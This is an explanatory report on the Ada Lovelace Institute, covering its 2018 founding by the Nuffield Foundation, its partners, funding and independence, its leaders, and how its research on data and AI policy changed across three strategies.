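# The Ada Lovelace Institute: its founding, its remit and its influence on UK AI policy

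## Why the Nuffield Foundation set up the institute in 2018

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a research institute in London that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, announced it in March 2018 and provided £5 million to run it for five years. Eight organisations joined as partners. The institute is named after Ada Lovelace (1815–1852), the mathematician who wrote about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She held that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". According to the institute's *Ensuring data and AI work for people and society* (2018), this remark later led Alan Turing to propose his test of machine intelligence.

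### Nuffield and the bioethics precedent

William Morris, Lord Nuffield, the founder of Morris Motors, created the Nuffield Foundation in 1943. Its purposes were "the advancement of social well-being", education, and the care of the elderly poor and the disabled, according to its *Strategy 2017–2022* (2017). By 2017 it mainly funded other people's research on education, welfare and justice. Universities held 133 of its 169 projects at the end of that year, according to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2017* (2019).

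The foundation also occasionally sets up its own institutions. In 1991 its trustees created the Nuffield Council on Bioethics to report on ethical questions in biology and medicine. The Medical Research Council and Wellcome have shared the cost since 1994, according to the council's *Funding* page. The council has no formal powers, and Tim Gardam, then Nuffield's chief executive, thought this and its independence from government helped explain its influence. In a speech, *Social well-being and data ethics* (2017), Gardam quoted the minute that led to the council, which expressed the hope that ethical inquiry could "anticipate the application of new techniques rather than follow after public disquiet".

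In its 2017 strategy, the Nuffield Foundation presented the Nuffield Council on Bioethics as a model it wanted to repeat in other fields. It also added a £20 million Strategic Fund for large projects to its usual spending of about £10 million a year. The strategy led to the creation of the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, which aims to improve the use of data and research in the family courts of England and Wales, and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

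Gardam acknowledged that data ethics differs from bioethics. Medicine has always had ethics built into its professional culture, and new treatments reach the public slowly and carefully, with few people able to use them. A digital product can go from idea to public use almost at once, and far more people can release one. The bioethics council also works alongside specialist regulators for embryo research and human tissue. For data, Gardam named the Information Commissioner's Office, which focuses on privacy and consent. A data ethics body without powers would probably have fewer obvious recipients for its advice.

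### From a convention to an institute

The earliest known public plan dates from June 2017, when the Nuffield Foundation launched its strategy and said it hoped to set up an independent "Convention on Data Ethics" in 2018. It was working on the idea with the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Statistical Society and two national academies, the Royal Society and the British Academy. On the day of the launch, the two academies published a joint report, *Data management and use: Governance in the 21st century*, in which they called for a new body to steward the whole system of data governance, with human flourishing as its guiding principle. Nuffield said it was considering how its convention could complement such a body.

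The plan for Ada and the academies' report came out together, and both academies were already working with Nuffield, so it is hard to say that the report led to Ada. Its influence on the thinking behind Ada is clearer. Gardam said that the report had done "much of the initial thinking" and took the phrase "human flourishing" from it. The academies later listed Ada among the changes of the 18 months after their report, in the Royal Society's *Data ownership, rights and controls*, but did not present it as a result of the report.

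On 10 July 2017 the minister Lord Ashton of Hyde told the House of Lords that the government supported Nuffield's planned convention and would contribute to it (Hansard, *Data Ethics Commission*, 2017). He did not say whether it would contribute money or ideas. In October the two academies held a seminar on what a stewardship body should do first. The seminar summary in the Royal Society's *Data management and use* identified a lack of foresight about ethical problems and suggested that Nuffield's convention could provide that foresight, perhaps on the model of the bioethics council.

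On 22 November, the government used the Budget to announce its own body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Nuffield's plan was already five months old, so Ada cannot have begun as a response to the centre. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) welcomed the news and placed the foundation's convention "upstream of government and regulation". A week later, *Letter from Ottoline Leyser to Lord Patel* (2017) gave the Royal Society's backing to both bodies and called their roles "different, complementary".

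Gardam set out the full proposal in December at the first Digital Ethics Summit run by techUK, the trade association for technology companies. techUK (2018) later wrote that the institute had been "first discussed" at this summit. That can be true only of the detailed proposal, since Nuffield had published the idea six months earlier and a minister had described it in Parliament. The body still had no settled name. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham (2017), opened her speech at the summit, *TechUK Data Ethics Summit*, with a story about Ada Lovelace's childhood, which may have been a coincidence.

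The formal announcement came on 27 March 2018. The Nuffield Foundation committed £5 million over five years, the first money to come out of the Strategic Fund. At £1 million a year, the new institute would be about the size of the bioethics council, which accounted for £1.1 million of Nuffield's charitable spending in 2017. Nuffield gave it three tasks:

- to bring together different voices and build a shared understanding of the ethical questions
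- to start research on how the technologies affect society and the groups within it
- to promote ethical practices that deserve public trust

In its announcement, Nuffield cited the allegations that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused Facebook data, as an illustration of why someone should think about such questions in advance. Dame Colette Bowe, a Nuffield trustee, also cited the first death of a pedestrian in a self-driving car crash, which had happened that month. She complained that public scrutiny tends to start only when something "goes wrong", and the institute was meant to hold the conversation "before a critical incident". This repeats the argument of the bioethics minute, applied to software. The plan was already nine months old, so neither event can explain why Nuffield founded Ada, but they made the case for it easier to put to the public.

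### What the eight partners contributed

Nuffield's list of collaborators had grown from four in June 2017 to eight by December. They were the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the Royal Society (the UK's academy of sciences), the British Academy (its counterpart for the humanities and social sciences), the Royal Statistical Society (a professional body for statisticians), the Wellcome Trust (a charity that funds health research), Luminate (a philanthropic funder), techUK and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. The announcement of March 2018 does not mention Luminate, which was then still the Governance & Citizen Engagement Initiative of Omidyar Network, another philanthropic organisation.

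There is no sign that the institute's partners contributed money. Nuffield presented the £5 million as its own commitment, and the institute's *Our Strategy 2019–2020* names only Nuffield as a funder. Nuffield may have hoped at the start that others would contribute. In June 2017 it had mentioned "other potential funders", and three funders had shared the costs of the bioethics council, its model for the institute, for over twenty years.

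The partners mostly gave advice. People from the partner organisations formed an initial Advisory Board while the institute was being set up, including Julie Maxton of the Royal Society, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society, Helen Margetts of the Alan Turing Institute and Antony Walker of techUK. Bowe also sat on the board. Computer Weekly's *£5m Ada Lovelace Institute launched to look into data ethics* reported simply that Nuffield had "consulted" its partners. The partners also lent their reputations to the institute, with supportive statements in the press release from the heads of the Turing and the Royal Society and from techUK's deputy chief executive.

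Nuffield appointed the board members itself after an open recruitment process, and the partners were not guaranteed seats. Gardam had wanted members to serve "in their own right as individuals".

techUK stands out from the others because its members include companies whose conduct the institute would presumably examine. Gardam argued that a discussion of data ethics that did not put the creators of the technology at its centre would end up "either ignored or irrelevant", and that some ethical awareness inside the banks before 2008 might have softened the financial crisis. These are reasons to involve industry, but they leave open how much influence it should have.

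### The founding remit

Three years later, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2021–24* (2021), Ada gave its founding objectives as follows:

1. to provide "the intellectual underpinning and long-term perspective" for framing ethical issues and seeing them coming
2. to be "an independent voice" that speaks for society and the public interest
3. to inform decision-makers, whether they work in government, industry, public bodies or civil society, in Britain or abroad

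These three objectives restate parts of the body of the March 2018 announcement, and are faithful at least to its wording. They describe the position Ada hoped to hold in public life. None comes from the announcement's list of tasks, which covers the staff's day-to-day work. Ada's prospectus of late 2018 stayed closer to the tasks, with three "core aims" of building evidence, convening diverse voices, and defining and informing good practice.

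The 2021 list leaves out some practical aims from the early plans. In 2018 Bowe talked about developing "codes of behaviour" for new uses of data and AI. Imogen Parker, who led the institute's development at Nuffield, wrote about building up practical ethical "case law". Gardam had hoped that the working parties might produce good software as well as advice, and suggested a fellowship programme to train people from technology companies in ethical thinking.

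Gardam also defined the subject more precisely than anyone did afterwards. The convention would consider uses of data and AI that were "not unlawful" but could do widespread harm or good, unsettle norms such as consent and ownership, lead to developments with unknown consequences, or give people different rights online and offline. It would leave breaches of existing law to the regulator.

The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation worked on many of the same issues as the institute. Gardam distinguished the two by describing three "spheres". The first was regulation, which was the responsibility of the Information Commissioner's Office. The second was wider oversight, which the academies called "stewardship". This belonged to the centre, whose job was to advise government, regulators and industry. The third sphere, the institute's, was outside government, where people with different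 interests could step back and consider the longer term. Gardam argued that it was needed because public bodies could not cover everything and, "as arms of government", should not try.

Ada's independence distinguished it from the government's centre more clearly than its subject matter did. Both bodies were meant to anticipate gaps in governance, set out best practice and understand the public's views. Ada's prospectus described its focus on "people and society" as distinctive, but an official ethics body could say the same. In a speech at techUK's Digital Ethics Summit, the digital minister Margot James described the centre as an expert body that would "advise the Government". Ada could choose its own questions and address its answers to anyone, including ministers who had not asked for advice.

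Ada is easier to distinguish from the Alan Turing Institute, which carries out research in data science and AI. Ada's founders wanted it to study how such technology affects people, and to hold deliberations about the technology as well as publish research. The two institutes were still close. Margetts directed the Turing's public policy programme, and Sir Alan Wilson, the Turing's chief executive in March 2018, welcomed Ada's creation in the press release and took charge of Ada six months later.

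### The first board and the disputed launch date

Wilson became Ada's executive chair in September 2018, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace Institute gets board to drive AI research for social good*. On 4 December, the Nuffield Foundation's *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute* named four people to serve with Wilson: Margetts, Shah, the social entrepreneur Alix Dunn and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price. Three of these first five members, counting Wilson, had come from partner organisations. Azeem Azhar, who runs the technology analysis business Exponential View, soon joined them. The board was still well short of the 12 to 15 members Gardam had imagined, and Nuffield promised further appointments in 2019.

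Ada did little work in its first year. The Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2018* listed £0.3 million of spending on it, out of a total of £18.3 million, and described Wilson as leading a "development phase". This phase consisted mostly of workshops and roundtables to settle the remit. Nuffield also paid £75,000 for a team at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence to survey the main ethical issues, to help Ada plan its research.

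This slow start explains most of the disagreement over when Ada began. DataIQ's *The institute aiming to keep AI and data in check* dates the launch to "late 2017", presumably with Gardam's speech in mind. Ada's first strategy says "early 2018", which fits the March announcement, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2025–28* (2025) gives only 2018. 2019 is the better date for full operation, because the board was still filling up that year and Ada's first published strategy starts from then. Even in its work plan for 2020, Ada called itself "an organisation in its infancy".

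## What independence means: money, governance and directors

In its strategy for 2021–24, the Ada Lovelace Institute called independence its "defining quality". It meant independence from government and industry, which let it choose its own subjects and take a long view. It described Nuffield's support as its "chief asset" in protecting that freedom. This makes sense with regard to companies and ministers, but leaves open how free Ada is of Nuffield, which pays most of its costs and appoints its leaders.

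### Independence from industry

In its 2021–24 strategy, Ada said it did not accept private-sector money or work for companies as a consultant or contractor. It gave much the same reason for both rules, which was to avoid even the perception of outside influence.

techUK's role as a founding partner does not break this rule, which covers only money and contracts. Companies can still take part in Ada's work in other ways. The strategy lists "research partnerships with researchers and technology developers" among Ada's methods, and people who work for technology companies can sit on its board.

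According to the University of Edinburgh's *Centre for Technomoral Futures Director is new Ada Lovelace Institute Oversight Board*, Nuffield appointed Shakir Mohamed, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Ali Shah, who led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, to Ada's oversight board. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, joined at the same time. Board members lead Ada's strategic development and advise on possible research questions, so an employee of a leading AI developer has some say in what Ada studies. Mohamed is only one of several members, who also include people from the consumer organisation Which? and the *Financial Times*, but a ban on company money does not prevent this kind of influence. Gardam would probably have defended the appointments, since he wanted the people who make the technology to be involved.

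Money from business can also reach Ada indirectly. By 2021 its funders included Luminate, one of the founding partners, whose money comes from eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Nuffield relies on an endowment worth £596 million at the end of 2025, with 72% of it in global equities, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements* (2025). Some of those shares are presumably in technology companies. Neither link gives a company a way to reward or punish Ada for what it publishes.

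It is unclear whether the ban still applies in 2026. The strategy that contains it has expired. Nuffield's 2025 accounts give only a total for Ada's outside grants and don't name the donors, so they don't show whether the ban is still in force or has been breached.

### Independence from government

Ada has no equivalent ban on public money. Ada's 2021–24 strategy names several public bodies as funders or partners:

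- The Arts and Humanities Research Council, which distributes public money for research, supported JUST AI, a network on the ethics of data and AI that Alison Powell led at the London School of Economics. The network included fellowships on racial justice and AI.
- The NHS AI Lab, the health service's AI programme, funded research on algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of the effects an automated system may have. The research was meant to inform the lab's work with AI developers.
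- The Geospatial Commission, a government body for location data, worked with Ada on a public dialogue about how to use such data. The strategy lists it as a partner and does not include it among the funders.

University College London also appears among the funders. The strategy gives no sums, so it is impossible to tell how much of Ada's outside money was public. The other funders were philanthropic, including the Health Foundation, which had a three-year partnership with Ada on data-driven systems and health inequalities.

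Some of Ada's links to government did not involve grants. Ada and the AI Council, an expert committee that advised the government, jointly published a report on legal ways to look after data. Dame Wendy Hall, who became Ada's chair in 2020, sat on the council. Ada's board also included a serving police officer, Chris Todd, for some years. He was a chief superintendent at West Midlands Police when he joined, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Four new board members appointed to Ada Lovelace Institute*. One of Ada's main early subjects was facial recognition, which police forces use.

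As a safeguard, before it takes on a funder or partner, Ada asks whether the arrangement would undermine its independence, or the perception of it. It also asks whether the arrangement fits its mission and strategy, whether it has the capacity to do the work well, and whether the likely impact is worth the resources. For public deliberation, in which members of the public hear evidence and make recommendations, Ada also requires decision-makers to have shown that they will listen and respond to the results. This should make it harder for a department to use a citizens' panel just for show.

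These are sensible tests, but Ada itself judges whether it passes them, and the strategy sets no upper limit on public funding. The NHS AI Lab is the clearest example of the risk. Ada advised the lab on impact assessment while also studying the health service's use of data-driven systems, so this funder had an interest in the findings. Ada's best protection is probably its core grant from Nuffield, which makes it easier to turn down a public contract or fall out with a department.

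### What it means to be a hosted centre

Ada has its own name, board and strategy, but it is a research centre hosted by the Nuffield Foundation, not a separate charity. Nuffield describes its centres as "semi-autonomous bodies" that are legally part of the foundation. It includes Ada in its accounts and employs Ada's staff. Ada's director belongs to the leadership team that plans for the whole foundation.

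Nuffield's trustees have overall responsibility for everything the foundation does, including Ada. Ada's board has no "formal fiduciary duties", so its members do not share the trustees' legal responsibility for the charity. The board's job is to steer Ada's thinking, protect its values and independence, and oversee its delivery, finances and risks "within frameworks set by the Trustees". Nuffield appoints the chair, the other board members and the director. In a serious dispute, the trustees would presumably make the final decision.

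Nuffield does keep some distance from Ada. In 2025 none of its trustees or senior managers sat on Ada's board. The other two centres it hosts each had one on their boards: Gavin Kelly, Nuffield's chief executive, at the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, and Rob Street, its director of justice, at the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory. But the bioethics council is better protected financially than Ada, because it has three core funders paying equal shares.

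Nuffield's Strategic Review of 2025 set new priorities for the whole foundation through five questions, which cover prosperity, inclusion, technology, climate and the effectiveness of institutions. Nuffield says its centres work "within the overall framework" of the review. This has not constrained Ada much so far. Technology is one of the five subjects, Ada published its own strategy in the same year, and there is no sign that Nuffield has blocked or altered Ada's research.

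The effect is easier to see in the choice of projects. Ada and Nuffield run a joint programme on AI in education, and Ada contributes to Nuffield's projects on young people's path to adulthood and on the justice system. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), Kelly wrote that these projects signalled "the beginning of greater collaboration" between the foundation and its centres. Joint work uses staff time that Ada could spend elsewhere. But Ada had listed education and justice as possible programmes in 2021, four years before the review, so it is hard to argue that Nuffield imposed those topics.

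Nuffield's strongest hold over Ada is that the funding it provides has an end date. Nuffield originally committed to five years of funding from 2018. Its accounts for 2024 gave 2026 as the end of Ada's funding, and its accounts for 2025 moved this to 2029. At the end of 2025, Nuffield's fund for Ada held £1.3 million, enough to cover Nuffield's share of the costs for about seven months at that year's rate, so the trustees will have to keep topping it up, as they did in 2024 and 2025.

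### What Ada spends

By 2022 Ada was spending about nine times as much as in 2018. The 2022 and 2023 figures below come from the Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023), and later figures come from the accounts for 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Ada's total spending | Outside grants received | Average number of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £2.72 million | £0.72 million | 19.8 |
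| 2023 | £2.99 million | £0.33 million | 27.3 |
| 2024 | £3.23 million | £1.86 million | 27.7 |
| 2025 | £2.87 million | £0.38 million | 26.4 |

Ada had reported a team of 16 in 2021, so its staff grew by about 70% in two years and then levelled off.

Outside grants vary from year to year because Ada may receive a grant in one year and spend it over several. Ada's spending from outside sources is a better guide to its dependence on Nuffield. Outside money paid for half of Ada's spending in 2024, but only about a quarter (£0.7 million) in 2025. Nuffield raised its own contribution from £1.6 million to £2.2 million, which covered about 60% of the fall in outside funding, and Ada's total spending fell by 11%. Ada therefore relied more on its founder in 2025 than in 2024. Its reserve of outside money also fell, from £0.6 million to £0.2 million at the end of the year.

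The Nuffield Foundation's accounts show that its contribution to Ada rose, but Ada's total spending fell and its outside grants fell by 80%. These figures for Ada contradict the text of the foundation's 2025 report, which refers to "increased expenditure" for Ada and the bioethics council, alongside more funding from third parties.

Nuffield promised Ada £5 million in 2018, an average of £1 million a year. In 2025 Ada spent £2.9 million, nearly three times that average and about 9% of Nuffield's charitable expenditure of £30.8 million. But the £2.9 million includes outside grants, while the 2018 commitment was Nuffield's alone. The 2025 figure also includes £0.7 million for Ada's share of Nuffield's overheads, and it is not clear whether the original £5 million was meant to cover such costs. A fairer comparison, without the outside grants, puts Nuffield's spending on Ada in 2025 at a little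 over twice the promised yearly average, without adjusting for inflation.

### Chairs and directors

Nuffield has appointed three chairs. The first, Sir Alan Wilson, came from the Alan Turing Institute. As executive chair, he led Ada's board and ran the institute for what the Nuffield Foundation's *Sir Alan Wilson appointed Executive Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* called an 18-month development phase. His first job was to recruit a board and a director. He retired in February 2020, according to the University of Southampton's *Wendy Hall appointed Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* (2020).

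Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, began a three-year term as chair on 1 June 2020. She knew government well. The university's *Professor Dame Wendy Hall appointed Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* (2020) notes that she had co-chaired the government's review of AI in 2017, was the UK's first AI Skills Champion and sat on the AI Council.

Dame Julie Maxton succeeded Hall in October 2023, also for three years. Maxton trained as a barrister, taught law in New Zealand and was registrar of the University of Oxford before she became executive director of the Royal Society in 2011. She still held that post when Nuffield chose her, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Dame Julie Maxton appointed as Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute*. She had also sat on the board of the Alan Turing Institute. Nuffield has often looked for Ada's leaders among the same small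 group of people, and Wilson and Maxton had each held a top post at one of Ada's founding partners.

Carly Kind, a human rights lawyer, became the Ada Lovelace Institute's first director on 15 July 2019. She had been legal director of Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance by states and companies. As a consultant she had advised governments, voluntary organisations and technology companies, and in 2018 she worked with the UN's special rapporteur on a report about AI and freedom of expression. The Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind appointed Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute* describes her role as building an executive team and developing Ada's research and policy priorities.

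Francine Bennett, a data scientist who had sat on Ada's board since 2019, became interim director in 2023 to cover Kind's maternity leave. She had co-founded Mastodon C, a data science consultancy, and been vice-president of data at Healx, a company that uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Francine Bennett to step in as Interim Director* (2023) gave her term as May to December. She stayed until June 2024 because Kind did not return to the post for long, if at all.

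Kind left in February 2024 to become Australia's Privacy Commissioner, starting on 26 February. The Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind will step down as Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute* wrongly called her the country's first. Australia's attorney-general, Mark Dreyfus, said in *Freedom of Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner appointments* that the government was bringing back a standalone post that its predecessors had abolished.

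Nuffield announced Gaia Marcus as the next director on 2 April 2024, and she started in June. Bennett returned to the board. Marcus had held senior data jobs in several parts of government, including the Cabinet Office, the Office for National Statistics and the department for housing and local government (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024). She had also worked for charities, including Parkinson's UK and Centrepoint, which supports homeless young people. In an earlier government post she had led work on the National Data Strategy. Ada and four other organisations had tried to shape the 2020 version of that strategy through workshops and a report. Her experience probably helps Ada get a hearing in Whitehall. But like Ada's second chair, she came to the job with close ties to the government whose policies Ada assesses.

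Marcus was still director and Maxton chair when Nuffield's trustees approved the 2025 accounts on 15 May 2026. Maxton's term was due to end that October. The accounts do not mention a renewal or a successor, so it is less certain who is chair at the end of 2026 than who is director.

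## How the remit changed across three strategies

The Ada Lovelace Institute has published strategies for 2019–20, 2021–24 and 2025–28. Gaia Marcus, its director, wrote in the third strategy that the world keeps changing but "Ada's core mission has not". The mission of making data and AI work for people and society, with the benefits justly shared, reads almost the same in all three, but the subjects Ada studies have changed much more.

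| | 2019–20 | 2021–24 | 2025–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem** | Law, ethics and public understanding lag behind technology | Data and AI shift power in society | States race for AI, a few companies dominate, protections weaken |
| **Goals** | Three objectives and four values | Six goals | Four objectives |
| **Subjects** | Data governance, the "algorithmic state", biometrics, health data, AI's carbon footprint | Biometrics, public-sector algorithms, regulation, health and Covid-19 technologies, accountability tools | AI in the public interest, public services, incentives to manage risk, concentrated power |
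| **Methods** | Research, working groups, public engagement | The same, plus fellowships and studies of technology in use | Participatory research, evaluation, policy analysis |
| **Audience** | Companies, policymakers, regulators, the public | The same, with more attention to civil society and researchers | Policymakers in the UK, EU and beyond, public-service staff, unions and consumer groups |

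### From values to accountability

In its first strategy, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that societies were "ill-equipped" to understand or shape what data and AI were doing to them. It named four values that the technology should serve:

- **Agency:** people should be able to make decisions about their lives and bodies without unwanted interference from data-driven technology.
- **Solidarity:** data and AI should strengthen communities and improve the lives of vulnerable groups.
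- **Equity:** everyone should share the benefits, not only "a powerful few".
- **Diversity:** systems should take account of different identities, and people should have a say in the institutions that govern their lives.

One of Ada's objectives was to find and remedy uses of AI that conflicted with the values. It did not explain what to do when the values conflict with each other. For example, a face-scanning system might protect a vulnerable group but interfere with everyone's agency.

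The central programme was Rethinking Data, which grew out of the two academies' work on data governance in 2017. It looked at how people talk about data, how organisations share and use it, and how the law regulates it. Another programme, on the algorithmic state, studied how data and AI affect people's dealings with public bodies, especially for people at risk. Biometrics and health data had their own programmes. The Institute was still consulting experts and looking for partners for its work on AI's carbon footprint.

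In its second strategy, the Ada Lovelace Institute dropped the list of values and wrote more about power. It set six goals: to investigate inequalities caused by data and AI, "rebalance power over data and AI", amplify people's voices, promote responsible care of data, anticipate new technologies, and make room for a wider range of scholars. To rebalance power, Ada wanted to develop and test ways of holding the makers and users of AI to account, such as audits, impact assessments and oversight bodies.

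The JUST AI network (Joining Up Society and Technology in AI) was already working towards the goal on scholarship. It mapped research on data and AI ethics across disciplines, held events to connect researchers, and looked for neglected subjects, including AI's effect on the environment. Its fellowships on racial justice began in 2020 and were ending by late 2022, when *The Ada Lovelace Institute in 2022* (Kind, 2022) reported that Ada had spent a year evaluating them. Kind did not give the results, but said the experience had contributed to a larger programme at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem, with Ada as a partner.

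### Impact assessment and the NHS AI Lab

An audit examines an algorithmic system that already exists. An algorithmic impact assessment ideally comes earlier, while the people planning a system can still change it. They set out what it is for, whom it may affect and what could go wrong. Ada first tried to establish common terms for this work in *Examining the Black Box*, a report with the charity DataKind UK. Ada also surveyed accountability policies around the world with the research institute AI Now and the Open Government Partnership.

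In its project for the NHS AI Lab, Ada turned the idea into a procedure. Its 2022 proposal applied to developers seeking medical images from a planned national platform. A developer would first answer questions about its system's purpose, possible harms and possible benefits, then discuss the answers with patients and members of the public in a workshop and revise them. A committee would consider the finished assessment when deciding whether to release the images. The assessment would become public, and the developer would revisit it as the system changed.

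The design gives the health service some leverage, because a developer that skips the assessment gets no data. That leverage exists only where a public body controls something the developer needs, so a company that trains its system on data from elsewhere could ignore the process. The assessment is also partly a forecast, which is why the later review matters.

### Brussels and the turn to foundation models

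Ada was interested in general AI regulation before ChatGPT was released. Its 2021 strategy included plans to inform the EU's AI Act, which puts the strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Ada opened an office in Brussels that year, and in 2022 it talked at length with British officials about their upcoming white paper on AI regulation.

Neither of Ada's first two strategies mentions foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT that developers can adapt to many tasks. *AI and digital ethics in 2023* (Tarran, 2023) reports that Ada's Andrew Strait was already voicing concern about ChatGPT at techUK's summit in December 2022, days after its release. But Kind's review of the year, published on 20 December, does not mention foundation models.

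The turn therefore came in 2023, when Ada responded to the white paper with a report, *Regulating AI in the UK*, and a briefing of the same name. Ada welcomed the government's spending on AI safety but argued that Britain's ambitions for AI depended on effective regulation at home. It also published a briefing on foundation models in the public sector. According to *Public sector use of AI*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the briefing found that officials had authorised such models only for demonstrations, prototypes and proofs of concept.

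By the end of 2023 Strait was blaming the industry as a whole. He told Computer Weekly that ChatGPT's release had shown how weak companies' responsibility practices were, and that companies had run such releases "as experiments on the public".

Ada says that it changed the text of the EU's AI Act. Kind wrote in 2022 that the European Parliament's latest version directly reflected some of Ada's recommendations. Her two examples were new provisions for updating the list of high-risk uses and a duty on the European Commission to consult groups affected by AI. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, had contributed to the research behind Ada's advice.

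The timing fits, since in 2021 Ada had published three proposals for strengthening the Act. But many other groups were working on the same law, and Kind did not say how she knew that the changes came from Ada, so the claim rests on Ada's word. She was also describing a draft, a year before the EU's institutions agreed on a final text. The European AI & Society Fund helps to pay for Ada's work and might be expected to praise it, but in *Meeting the AI challenge in 2024* it credited Ada with working hard to get civil society heard at the UK's AI Safety Summit, rather than with the changes to the Act.

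Ada's agenda after the deal is better documented in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute*. Dunlop, who led Ada's European policy work, wanted the EU to restart work on a directive on liability for AI, because people harmed by AI could still struggle to prove their case. He also expected little from the planned code of practice for general-purpose models, which looked to him voluntary and led by industry. He thought companies would put commercial interests ahead of safety unless the EU made the outcome binding.

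Dunlop and Merlin Stein had just published a paper on what AI regulators could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency requires outside evaluation throughout a product's life, which narrows the gap between what companies know and what regulators know. It also gives patient representatives a part in approving medicines. Dunlop thought the AI Act's advisory forum could give the public a similar role.

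### AI in public services

After the British government changed in 2024, ministers hoped AI would help them improve services without spending much more. In *AI in the public sector*, Ada sorted the arguments for this into two kinds: that AI might make a service cheaper or faster, and that it might make the service better. Ada then reviewed its own research on the subject and published two summaries in 2025.

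The first, *Learn fast and build things*, came out in March. Anna Studman, Imogen Parker and Elliot Jones drew on more than 30 studies covering health, education, social care and government as a whole (Government Transformation, *New report calls for strategic rethink in Government AI adoption*). They found that officials lacked shared terms for AI and worked with inconsistent data. The public sector did not fully know where AI was succeeding (Burges Salmon, *Strengthening AI foundations in the public sector*). Some frontline professionals were reluctant to use the tools (Allott, 2025, *Some frontline professionals reluctant to use AI tools, research finds*). Ada argued that staff and the public would accept AI only if it fitted "existing social systems, values and trust".

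That May, Parker, an associate director at Ada, addressed the lack of evidence in *Do we need a ‘What Works Centre’ for public sector AI?*, which argued for a dedicated centre to study how well AI performs in particular services.

The second summary, *Licence to build* (Parker, 2025), covered public opinion. It combined four surveys of about 16,000 people in total with more detailed studies of about 400, and reported that people judge each use of AI separately. In Ada's surveys with the Alan Turing Institute, the benefits people saw in uses such as cancer assessment stayed broadly constant over two years, but their concerns grew. Overreliance on technology was the most common worry about AI in cancer assessment, welfare decisions and police facial recognition.

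People also preferred a system that a human could explain over a more accurate one, and distrusted the motives of the companies supplying public services. In 2023, 62% wanted laws to ban some uses of AI and guide the rest. In 2025, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

Both summaries are limited to Ada's own research, so any gaps in that research carry over. Parker acknowledged this limitation in the second summary. She also warned that studies of public attitudes can miss heavy users of public services, who have the most at stake and are often vulnerable.

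*A learning curve?*, a review of AI in British education that Ada and Nuffield published in early 2025, used broader evidence, drawing on existing research and discussions with educators, policymakers and technology experts. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *2025 Annual report and financial statements*, the review found that AI was increasingly visible in schools, but most teachers used it informally and few of the uses had been tested. It also found that products varied widely in accuracy, openness and handling of data. The review called for independent evidence on privacy, fairness and effectiveness before schools adopted AI on a large scale.

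Nuffield and Ada then began work on AI in exams and other assessment, and on AI in careers guidance. Reports on both are due in 2026. Researchers in a related trial are developing a way to compare careers advice from AI with advice from human advisers, which would provide the kind of evidence the review found missing.

In May 2026 Ada turned to the government's financial case for AI. Official estimates put the possible savings and productivity gains at up to £45 billion a year. In *Measuring up: Evaluating claims about AI and productivity in the UK public sector*, Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies examined the studies behind such claims.

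Productivity is the ratio of what an organisation produces to what it uses. An umbrella maker can compare its sales with its costs, but a state school charges nothing, so statisticians have to estimate the quantity and quality of what it provides. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026) explained that most of the studies measure time or money saved and do not establish whether the service improved.

Deshmukh and Davies found other weaknesses. Few studies counted the lifetime cost of the technology or followed up a pilot after it ended. In some, workers estimated how much time AI had saved them but could not answer that a task had taken longer. In others, researchers split jobs into tasks and asked an AI system which ones AI could do, often without consulting anyone who did the job. AI companies influenced much of the research, and positive results got most of the attention.

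Markson (2026) writes in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* that the civil service was also adopting tools that produce such estimates automatically, which would spread the errors. Ada recommended that researchers report ranges instead of single figures, measure the quality of services, combine several methods and take account of the setting.

In a small study by Ada, social workers thought that AI transcription could make their work faster and better, leaving more time for the people they help. Some managers implied that they might use the saved time to increase caseloads. That would raise productivity at first, but could lower it later if overworked staff made mistakes or left. The briefing weakens the case for the £45 billion figure, but it offers no estimate of its own, so it doesn't show that the true figure is small.

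### Advanced AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 strategy describes several popular views of AI, but the institute expects each to prove "incomplete" and does not build its strategy on any of them. Some people look forward to an AI companion that takes over human drudgery. Others see AI as an existential threat that overshadows every current harm, as a trivial novelty, or as a source of harm that falls mostly on vulnerable people.

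One of its reasons is uncertainty about how AI will develop. Ada pointed out that experts disagree about how to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) and about whether it is possible at all. But it also accepted that AI capabilities could accelerate at an unprecedented rate, within years or decades, and bring sweeping changes to society.

Another reason is that AI already does harm. After the AI Safety Summit of 2023, Ada said that many people in industry, universities and civil society had rejected the summit's focus as "overly narrow", a remark quoted in *After the Summit* (2023). Dunlop welcomed the summit's declaration and the new AI Safety Institute, but wanted Britain to enforce existing laws that apply to AI and pass new ones.

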